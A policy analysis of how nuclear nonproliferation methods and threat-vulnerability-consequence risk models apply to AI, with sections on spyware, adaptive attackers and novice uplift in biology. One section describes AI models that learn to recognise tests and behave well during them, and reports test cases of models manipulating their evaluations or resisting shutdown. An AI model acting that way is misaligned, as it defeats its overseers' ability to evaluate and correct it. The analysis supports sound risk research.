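# Applying nonproliferation analysis to AI security risks

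## Background: how nonproliferation analysis works and why it was turned to AI

Nonproliferation analysis is the set of methods that governments and researchers use to judge who could acquire a dangerous weapon, by what route, how fast, and whether anyone would notice. Most of these methods come from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Proliferation here means the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. Diffusion is the broader, more ordinary spread of a technology through trade, publication, imitation and falling cost, which does not require anyone to break a rule. The two can overlap, because a state can build much of a weapons programme from goods and knowledge it obtained lawfully.

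A nonproliferation analyst studying a country asks whether its government wants nuclear weapons, why it wants them, and what it still lacks. The analyst also asks which routes would supply what is missing, how long each would take, and whether outsiders would detect the work early enough to act. For about a decade, researchers have been asking similar questions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often referring explicitly to the nuclear case.

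### The treaty, the inspectors and other sources of evidence

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the legal foundation of the nuclear system. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Five of them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and commit to pursuing disarmament. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and all four built nuclear weapons. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while party to the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. None is publicly known to have obtained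 one while still a member.

Getting the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon; design and assembly are simpler. Uranium must be enriched before it can be used in a weapon, which means raising its concentration of the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can be rearranged to enrich it for bombs. Plutonium forms inside ordinary reactors, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. Inspectors can track both metals because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. They are the classic example of a controlled item, an input or product that a control regime counts and restricts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the inspections, estimates that one weapon takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics quoted by Baker think a competent designer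 could use an eighth to a half of those amounts.

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state reports what material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the state's records, while cameras and tamper-evident seals monitor the material between visits. The IAEA bases the interval between inspections (one, three or twelve months, depending on the material) on how long a state would need to make a weapon, so that it would discover a diversion before the weapon was finished. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*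 (2026).

Export controls work on the supply side. A government requires firms to get a licence before selling listed goods, such as centrifuge parts, abroad, and it can refuse. Refusals slow the buyer down, and attempted purchases leave evidence. Baker gives the example of Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral that can shield against radiation, between 2002 and 2006. Syria later told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. Deliveries stopped at the Syrian agency's request after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been an undeclared reactor. Governments can monitor only some of this trade. Elmore's nuclear engineering dissertation, *Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework* (2014), describes them as overwhelmed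 by the volume of legal and illicit trade.

National intelligence agencies supply much of the rest of the information, through satellites, spies, intercepted communications and their own monitoring of trade. They share what they find with the IAEA voluntarily and inconsistently, yet Baker concludes that their tips appear irreplaceable for locating secret nuclear sites. Baker tentatively suggests that inspecting a site is useful even after an intelligence service has found it, because other governments may distrust one country's secret evidence and give more weight to an IAEA finding. States decide how to respond to the finding. The IAEA can report a serious case to the United Nations Security Council, but the NPT specifies no penalties.

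### Iraq and the change in safeguards

For two decades the inspectors concentrated on declared activity, meaning activity that a state had reported to them. The agreements under which they worked, called comprehensive safeguards agreements, gave them little means of finding undeclared activity, which a state hides. The gap had reasons behind it. Experts cited by Baker say the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to spot secret plants and report them, and also thought that few states could master the whole chain of nuclear production alone. (Baker adds that these explanations usually come with little documentary support.)

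Iraq showed that the arrangement could miss a nuclear weapons programme. The country belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while pursuing a bomb at secret facilities. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after the Gulf War, and Baker writes that Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons.

As far as Baker could establish, no state has ever tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, so the accounting seems to have worked as designed. But checking declared material does not show whether a state has declared everything. Iraq evaded the accounting by building secret facilities. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the IAEA did not notice under these agreements.

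Governments responded by negotiating a second kind of agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts one must also tell the IAEA about uranium mines, centrifuge workshops, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and other buildings on the same site as a nuclear facility. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some qualifications, they may also go anywhere else in the country and wipe surfaces to collect particles of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, 144 of which also had Additional Protocols.

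The IAEA also changed how it reasons about a country. Its own *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) dates the practice of considering the "State as a whole" to the early 1990s. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the agency now aims to detect diversion of declared material, secret production or processing inside declared facilities, and undeclared material or activity anywhere in the country. To plan this work, it analyses the plausible paths by which the state could acquire material for a weapon, a technique that a later section describes in detail.

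Verifying that a state has no undeclared nuclear material is harder than checking the material it has declared. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used the protocol's access rules to visit three undeclared locations in Iran, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all three. Baker nonetheless calls the protocols nearly untested, since no state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while under one. The protocols may deter cheating, or the states willing to sign them may mostly have nothing to hide.

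### Barriers, pathways and motives

Inspectors collect evidence about what a state is doing. Analysts also need to estimate what it could do next, and they have built several kinds of formal methods to do so. Elmore divides most of the methods that deal with technical means into barrier methods and pathway methods.

A barrier method scores how hard each obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is to overcome. SAPRA, a tool from the French nuclear company AREVA, divides the work into diverting the material, moving it to another site, converting it into a usable form, and building the weapon. Its score for a given fuel cycle depends partly on the country's technical profile. Other tools weight the obstacles by polling experts. Barrier methods are easy to build and run, so they are useful to engineers looking for the weakest points in a planned reactor. But they assume that a state won't look for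 ways around the obstacles. A state that cannot manufacture a component may score as blocked when it could buy the component abroad, and a state that works on two routes at once may learn things on one that make the other easier.

Pathway methods follow the whole sequence of steps to the weapon and let the proliferator choose among sequences. RIPA, an early method from Sandia National Laboratories, was based on the logic of fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how a system can fail, and calculated the cost and duration of each route. Brookhaven National Laboratory built a model in which the proliferator moves from stage to stage with set rates of progress, failure and detection. Researchers at Texas A&M University used a Bayesian network, a web of linked probabilities that an analyst revises as evidence arrives. For example, news that a state has learned to make uranium hexafluoride,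 the gas that centrifuges spin, raises the estimate for every route that needs the gas. Elmore considers pathway methods more realistic, but notes that they need detailed information about the adversary and that, with so many possible routes, their output is suspect until tested against real cases.

Neither approach alone shows whether a government wants the bomb. Some analysts therefore estimate motives, which the field calls the demand side, from factors such as rivalry with neighbours, alliances, the type of regime and the openness of the economy. South Korea and Taiwan both tried to develop nuclear weapons between the 1960s and the 1980s. The United States pressed both to stop, and in Elmore's reading the alliance and American protection mattered more to them than a bomb of their own. North Korea made the opposite choice and accepted great hardship for it, though it broke its isolation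 when it needed to, trading missile technology to Pakistan for centrifuges.

In a dissertation, Elmore tries to join the two sides by simulating hundreds or thousands of separate actors, each pursuing its own aims with incomplete information. Some seek weapons, some try to stop those who do, and most are neutral. Elmore ran the simulation on past programmes, including those of France, South Africa, Iraq and Sweden, and claims only limited validation for it. That caution is sensible, because a modeller who already knows how a programme ended can adjust the inputs until the simulation ends the same way, which is impossible when forecasting.

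### How the methods reached AI

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions whose abilities depend on billions of internal numbers, called model weights. Developers set the weights through training, which repeatedly adjusts them using enormous quantities of data. Using the model means running new inputs through the finished weights. Training and use both require computing power, or compute, which is measured in operations performed or in chips. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips for long periods, while answering a single question takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Other developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, so an outsider who wants the weights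 has to steal them.

Researchers turned to nuclear precedents partly because nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a very large scale. The precedents also had a practical use, because anyone who proposes an international rule on AI soon has to explain how states would check that others were following it. Baker studied nuclear inspection for this purpose, concentrating on AI training runs that need large numbers of specialised chips.

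*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest review of this literature. It covers 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. The review excludes studies that only argue for extending existing law to AI weapons, and it probably missed any studies that borrowed a nuclear technique without mentioning its origin. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas.

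Some studies examine the early development of a transformative technology, mainly the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the failed attempts at international control after the war. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research secret, which had limited success at best. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a long, secret lead at the end.

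Another area is international security and strategy, where writers adapt ideas about deterrence and arms races. Some also propose nonproliferation in the narrow sense, with governments controlling the supply of advanced chips much as they control fissile material. For example, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposes that member states regulate the most capable AI at home, share its benefits, and together withhold essential inputs from states that don't join.

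A third area of work covers international institutions and agreements, and the most common model is the IAEA. The remaining studies deal with domestic safety regulation and look to the regulators of nuclear power and aviation. They propose requiring developers to show in advance that risks stay below a set limit, setting rules on who pays after a catastrophe, and making incident reporting compulsory, among other measures. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic that domestic AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

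Early studies often looked to the 1940s, when scientists feared a weapon that did not yet exist. More recent ones look to the IAEA, the NPT and arms control treaties, which states created after the weapon was built. Hatz suggests that the speed of AI development caused this shift, and warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

Much of this writing conflates borrowing a method from nonproliferation with borrowing an institution. A researcher can borrow a method without anyone's permission, for example by listing the ways a criminal group might get hold of a powerful model (stealing the weights, downloading an open-weight model, paying for access under a false name) and estimating the time, cost and visibility of each. Hatz describes a much-cited study of chip controls, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, as mainly adapting the logic of controlling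 inputs. Borrowing an institution means founding something like the IAEA, with member states, a budget, legal rights of entry and somebody to act on its findings. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI called for an international body similar to the IAEA. Experts at a Washington meeting in February 2026 found lessons for AI in nuclear history but thought that designs copied from the IAEA might not apply, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

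A method and an institution can also fail separately. In Iraq the institution was working as its founders had intended, but the analysis behind it was too narrow. Now the institution is under strain. In May 2026 the conference that reviews the NPT every five years ended without agreement for the third time in a row. By November members of Iran's parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. An analyst estimating how quickly Iran could produce a weapon would use the same technique whether Iran stayed in the treaty or left, but she would have much worse figures to work with if it left and the inspectors had to leave the country.

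## Threat, vulnerability and consequence as parts of AI risk

When a government or criminal group acquires a new capability, the harm depends on whether it decides to use the capability, whether the attack works, and how much damage the attack does. American security agencies commonly divide risk into threat (who might attack and with what means), vulnerability (how likely an attack is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm follows). The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies this scheme to AI, drawing on workshops about biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and military uses of AI.

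### The formula and what goes into it

Analysts often write the scheme as the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. In its numerical form, threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Their product is the expected loss, which is the average loss per period over many such periods.

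Suppose, using invented figures, that a water company has a 0.2 chance of someone attacking its control system this year, that an attack has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, and that a successful attack would cost $50 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $50 million = $1 million a year. If AI tools double both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds, the expected loss quadruples to 0.4 × 0.2 × $50 million = $4 million. The company can do little about how many people want to attack it, but it could bring the expected loss back to $1 million by cutting the chance of success to 0.05.

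Engineers used calculations of this kind to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). For a city such as New Orleans, the threat is the frequency of storm surges of each height, the vulnerability is the chance that the levees and pumps fail under a given surge, and the consequence is the resulting deaths and damage.

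The Federation of American Scientists uses the formula mainly to find where action would do the most good. Polio vaccination made populations far less vulnerable to the virus without eliminating it. During the Cold War, hotlines between capitals reduced the chance that a misunderstanding would start a nuclear war, and later treaties limited the damage a war could do by restricting the size of arsenals.

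It also treats threat as intent multiplied by capability. AI mostly adds capability, by letting an attacker work faster, reach more targets and tailor messages to each. Intent becomes harder to judge when a government or company delegates decisions to software, because outsiders may mistake the software's output for a deliberate choice.

Vulnerabilities can be technical or institutional. An adversary can exploit a technical vulnerability by corrupting the data a model learns from, feeding false signals to its sensors, or hiding instructions in text the model will read (prompt injection). Dependence on a few data centres, cables and power lines is also a technical vulnerability. Institutional vulnerabilities lie in the organisation that uses the model. It may lack staff who understand both the software and the work, or it may reward managers for the number of AI systems they introduce rather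 than for testing them well. Employees may accept a wrong output because the system is usually right, and may lose the skill to notice mistakes. The Federation considers vulnerability the part of risk that defenders can often shape most directly, because it results from their own choices.

### From one person to relations between states

The scheme works at very different scales, though the kind of loss varies with the scale. At the smallest, the loss falls on one person. In 2024, someone connected a camera in smart glasses to a commercial face-search service, which matched a stranger's face to web pages showing it. An AI model then read the pages and inferred the stranger's name, job and other details. The threat here could be a stalker or a secret police officer. The vulnerability is that anyone can photograph the victim's face, and the victim may not control the web pages where it appears.

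Commercial spyware is a more established danger to individuals. Governments buy it from private firms and plant it on targets' phones to read their messages and follow their movements. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* reports that after the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, investigators found Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group, on devices belonging to his family and associates. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, has identified 48 governments that pursue exiled critics, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

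Spyware has also spread in a way that nonproliferation analysts would recognise, since a government that cannot write it can buy it. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought hacking tools or services. Governments have tried to restrict the supply through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 the group added systems for delivering and operating intrusion software to its control list. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered tools and information they exchange to repair flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. Each member still makes its own licensing decisions. Israel is not a member, although it follows the lists.

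France and the United Kingdom launched a broader effort, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024. It deals with states as buyers and users of hacking tools as well as exporters. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is "voluntary and non-binding". Its supporters back steps such as banning vendors that behave illegally, according to CyberScoop's *Voluntary ‘Pall Mall Process’ seeks to curb spyware abuses*. Twenty-one countries signed the code at first, and 27 had signed by July 2026.

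There is little sign so far that the code has worked. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), from a coalition of technology companies, cites a study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament that found hardly any evidence that signatories had changed how they handle these tools. Spyware companies or their technical infrastructure remained in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The code has had only about a year to take effect, and outsiders would struggle to see a change of practice in such a secretive trade. Still, the code is not binding, and The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand* reported that participants at the 2025 conference in Paris were already worried that vendors would stay away. In terms of the formula, export controls and codes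 of conduct reduce the capability of would-be attackers. A phone manufacturer that fixes the flaw a spyware product relies on reduces vulnerability instead, and protects its users from every customer of that product.

An organisation has more ways to fail than a person does, because its systems depend on one another. The malware NotPetya spread automatically from network to network and caused disruption far beyond its original target. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to add more such dependencies. For example, an intruder who cuts the power to a data centre also disables any analysis a hospital or army was running there. An AI developer also faces the risk that a thief could copy its model weights, and the loss would then include every later misuse of the stolen model.

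Between states, much of the harm depends on how the other side interprets an event. A rival's military AI is harder to assess from outside than its missiles, which can be counted. A government canneasily tell neither how capable the system is nor whether a human approves each decision as the rival promises. In a crisis, it may therefore assume the worst about a system that barely works. It may also distrust a correct warning from its own early-warning system because it suspects that an adversary has corrupted the underlying data. A single loss figure fits such cases poorly, because a state's response to one incident can become the threat in the next.

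These scales also connect. Spyware buyers have used the same products against members of the European Parliament and American diplomats, whose contacts and movements interest foreign governments. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that large commercial AI models create another connection. Companies train these models partly on personal information collected from the web or bought from data brokers. The information that advertisers use to reach people can also help armies find them, which is part of what armies call intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

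Khlaaf and colleagues argue that keeping the model weights private would not solve the problem. Researchers have recovered pieces of training data just by querying models and studying the answers. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a record can expose that record to someone who compares the model before and after. A 2024 American executive order restricted the sale of bulk personal data to countries of concern, but it did not cover models trained on such data. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want developers to remove personal data from training sets, and armed forces to consider building separate models whose data and labour they can trace to the source.

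Their main precedents are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza and that relied on personal data to select or locate targets. As they acknowledge, none of the three is a commercial general-purpose model. The precedents show that armies will use personal data for targeting, but not how much useful data an adversary could extract from a commercial model. In the smart-glasses case, which they also cite, a face-search service supplied the personal details at the moment of use, so a model trained on no personal data could have done the same job. Restricting face search would probably do more to prevent such misuse than their remedy of removing personal data from the training data. Their broader complaint is more convincing, that debates about AI and proliferation have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while AI was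 already being used for surveillance and targeting.

Multiplying probability by consequence does not settle how to compare harms of different scales. An expected loss of one life a year may mean one death every year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year of a million deaths. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished the risk that one individual faces from the risk that society faces of an event with many victims, and observed that people do not simply add harms up. Most people would regard one person disabled for a year as worse than 365 people each disabled for a day. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West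 complain that AI companies now estimate the risks and also decide which are acceptable.

### When attackers respond to the defence

The best-known objection to the formula is that human attackers, unlike storms, can study defenses before choosing where to strike. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that the formula leaves out correlations among its three parts and cannot show a defender how best to divide a budget.

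Multiplying averages understates the risk when threat and vulnerability are positively correlated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two companies each stand to lose 50. An attack succeeds with probability 0.02 at the well-defended company and 0.18 at the other. Attackers notice the difference, so the chance of an attempt is 0.04 at the first and 0.36 at the second. The averages are 0.1 for success and 0.2 for an attempt, as for the water company, and multiplying them gives an expected loss of 1 per company. The true average loss is (0.04 × 0.02 + 0.36 × 0.18) ÷ 2 × 50 = 1.64. An analyst working with averages would miss more than a third of the risk, because attackers concentrate on the weaker company.

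Analysing each company separately would correct that error, but it would not help with an attacker who reacts to the analysis. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, for which the defender has probably prepared, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to work. The attacker picks the middle one, so the attacks at the top of the list now have a probability of zero. A different attacker might trust the defender's judgement and choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, in which case the same ranking would be correct only because the attacker had read it.

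Secrecy does not remove the problem, as Brown and Cox show with another example. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting them to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the formula favours putting everything into defending against B. But the attacker may be able to investigate before acting. Their assumptions imply these expected deaths:

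| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle case, the attacker has a 0.4 probability of discovering that B would fail and switching to A, which the defender has left exposed. A defender who does not know how much the attacker can learn does better to protect against both plans, because the worst result is then 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Brown and Cox call this robust optimisation, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the attack probabilities the defender cannot rule out. Cox recommends a related method for when the defender can predict the attacker's response. The defender works out the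 attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then picks the defence that leaves the least damage after that reply. Pathway methods made a similar correction in nuclear analysis by taking into account that a state may look for a way around each barrier.

AI makes this objection more pressing. An attacker who can use an AI tool to search thousands of networks for weaknesses before committing to a target moves down the table. An estimate that only raises each attack's probability of success would leave out the attacker's better choice of target.

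Defenders of the formula have several answers. Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, developed a version that defines each term precisely and gives a first estimate of how damage at one site affects others. Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article prompted Brown and Cox's criticism, called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator and replied that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox's rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), argued that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. Brown and Cox wanted the government to abandon the framework.

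The National Research Council judged the formula inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, because a choice that affects one part also affects the others, but accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sound way to break a risk down. The Federation of American Scientists likewise calls the formula a heuristic. The Council's middle position seems right for AI too. An analyst can use the three parts to check that she has left nothing out, but should model the attacker's choices before advising anyone where to spend money.

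### When the AI system is itself the attacker

Analysts who divide risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence assume that the attacker and the weakness are separate. In a burglary, for example, the burglar is the threat and an unlocked window is the vulnerability. An AI system that acts against its operators' wishes does not fit this division, because the flaw in its training or supervision also makes it the attacker.

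The Federation of American Scientists describes how this could happen. Developers train a model to score well on a measure, such as the approval of human raters, that only approximates what they want. A capable model may learn to win approval without being accurate. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave well during them, so the developers see no fault to correct. Its operators then give it passwords, access to data and permission to act, because it would be of little use without them. The model then resembles a disloyal employee, who is dangerous because he already has access to the organisation's systems.

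An analyst who counts only human attackers as threats would set threat to zero for such a system, so the formula would give zero risk however weak the safeguards were. One remedy is to treat harmful behaviour by the model as a hazard with its own frequency, as engineers do for pump failures. But a model, unlike a pump, might behave differently when it is being tested. The frequency measured in tests would then be too low, which is another form of the adaptive attacker problem.

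How much this matters depends on whether AI will remain a tool. Some researchers expect that it will, and that humans will continue to supply the intent. Others expect increasingly autonomous systems to pursue aims that nobody gave them. In controlled tests, some models have manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics object that the tests were artificial and sometimes prompted the behaviour. They also argue that a model's ability to act this way under pressure does not show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

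Defenders can act before this dispute is settled. Narrowing an AI system's permissions limits what it can attempt, makes a harmful action less likely to succeed and reduces the damage if one does. It also limits a human intruder who has taken control of the system. Changing all three factors at once complicates the risk calculation, but the measure is still a good one. The Federation recommends treating access control, monitoring and shutdown procedures as part of the security boundary, alongside defences against outsiders.

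### Probabilities without data

The water company's figures were invented, and for many AI risks an analyst has little more than invented figures to work with. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) distinguishes randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, from ignorance of what is on the faces. Cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, but an AI catastrophe has no such record, so the uncertainty about it is mostly ignorance. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of sceptics put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference.

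Lohn illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. If you assume the hidden faces resemble those you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. You can be sure of only one star among the six faces, so the degree of belief the evidence supports is 1/6. All three hidden faces could also have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures how much you don't know, which the single figure of 1/3 doesn't show.

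The same method applies to expert opinion. An analyst records three numbers that add up to one: the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, the expert's certainty that it will not, and the remaining ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 claims to understand the matter fully and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. An expert who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 claims to know almost nothing. Yet the second answer also yields a probability of 0.25 if the analyst ignores the ignorance and compares only the evidence on each side, since 0.001 is a quarter of 0.004. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

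*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike any past event to estimate its probability from history, and that no adequate theory exists to deduce it from. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that nobody can list all the harms that the most advanced AI might cause. Lohn's method still requires someone to name a catastrophe before experts can weigh the evidence for it, so it helps little with harms that nobody has imagined.

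Analysts can still make some use of numbers when data are missing. The National Research Council notes that even in established fields, risk estimates are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. An agency can also give less weight to the figure it trusts least. The Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its grant formulas so that its priorities would depend less on guesses about who would attack and how.

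Measuring how much AI changes an attacker's chances can also be useful when an analyst doesn't know what those chances were before. Suppose the water company knows only that the chance of an attempt is between 0.05 and 0.4 and the chance of success is between 0.02 and 0.4. Its expected loss could be anywhere from 0.05 to 8, a range too wide for setting a budget. But if AI doubles both chances and attackers do not switch targets, the expected loss quadruples wherever in that range it started.

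## How much AI adds to a malicious actor's abilities

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other tools and information available. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only search engines, textbooks, videos and ordinary software. A model's uplift depends on who is using it, what they are attempting and what they could have used instead.

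How much a model adds to a malicious actor's abilities is different from how capable the model is. A model that can answer every question on a virology exam adds nothing for a virologist who already knows the answers, and little for a student who could have looked them up. A much weaker model may greatly help a fraudster who uses it to write ten thousand letters overnight.

Uplift also differs from intent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In the risk formula, uplift raises an attacker's capability and chance of success. Uplift may affect intent indirectly if someone who had thought an attack hopeless reconsiders.

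Analysts can state uplift as a ratio or as a difference, and the two measures can rank actors differently. For example, a thousand lone attackers might each have a 0.1% chance of success, and one state programme a 50% chance. If AI doubles each lone attacker's chance and raises the state's to 60%, the ratio is 2 for the lone attackers and 1.2 for the state, but the difference is 0.1 percentage points for each lone attacker and 10 for the state. The expected number of successes rises by 1 for the lone attackers as a group and by 0.1 for the state.

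### Why information has rarely been enough

For decades, the main reason to expect better information to add little to a malicious actor's abilities was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and that written instructions do not convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made this argument about nuclear weapons design in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed American weapons designers, who stressed judgement acquired over years of work beside experienced colleagues.

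Some historical evidence supported this view. By 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory, but Britain did not test its first bomb until 1952. Los Alamos itself had needed little more than two years to develop the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped testing weapons and training designers, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb.

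The delays are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. In a well-known counterexample from the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, but not to build it. They had a credible design within about three years.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) extended the argument to biology by studying several state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Living material behaves unpredictably, and a procedure that works in one laboratory often fails in another. Success therefore depended on keeping skilled people together and letting them teach one another, which secrecy made harder. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed.

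Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments rely too heavily on this argument. They cite people without formal training who did difficult technical work from written sources, and argue that a language model can put much of the supposedly tacit skill into words.

AI could weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier by coaching a novice, working out why an attempt failed, or doing the skilled work itself. How much this helps depends on the hardest remaining step. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of success at each of the first four and a 1% chance at the fifth. The overall chance is 0.5⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.06%. If AI makes the first four steps certain, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, but only to 1%. Someone who believes in the tacit-knowledge barrier expects the chance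 at the fifth step to stay at 1%, even with AI's help.

### What happened when novices used AI

AI models surpassed human specialists on written tests some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, asks practical troubleshooting questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

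Novices can use some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, roughly a 3.4-fold difference. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain was largest in one coding task, where average scores were 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. On a long-form virology test, the two groups did about equally well.

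Laboratory work is the better test of tacit knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind, with 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before assignment, four hours on using AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

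The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

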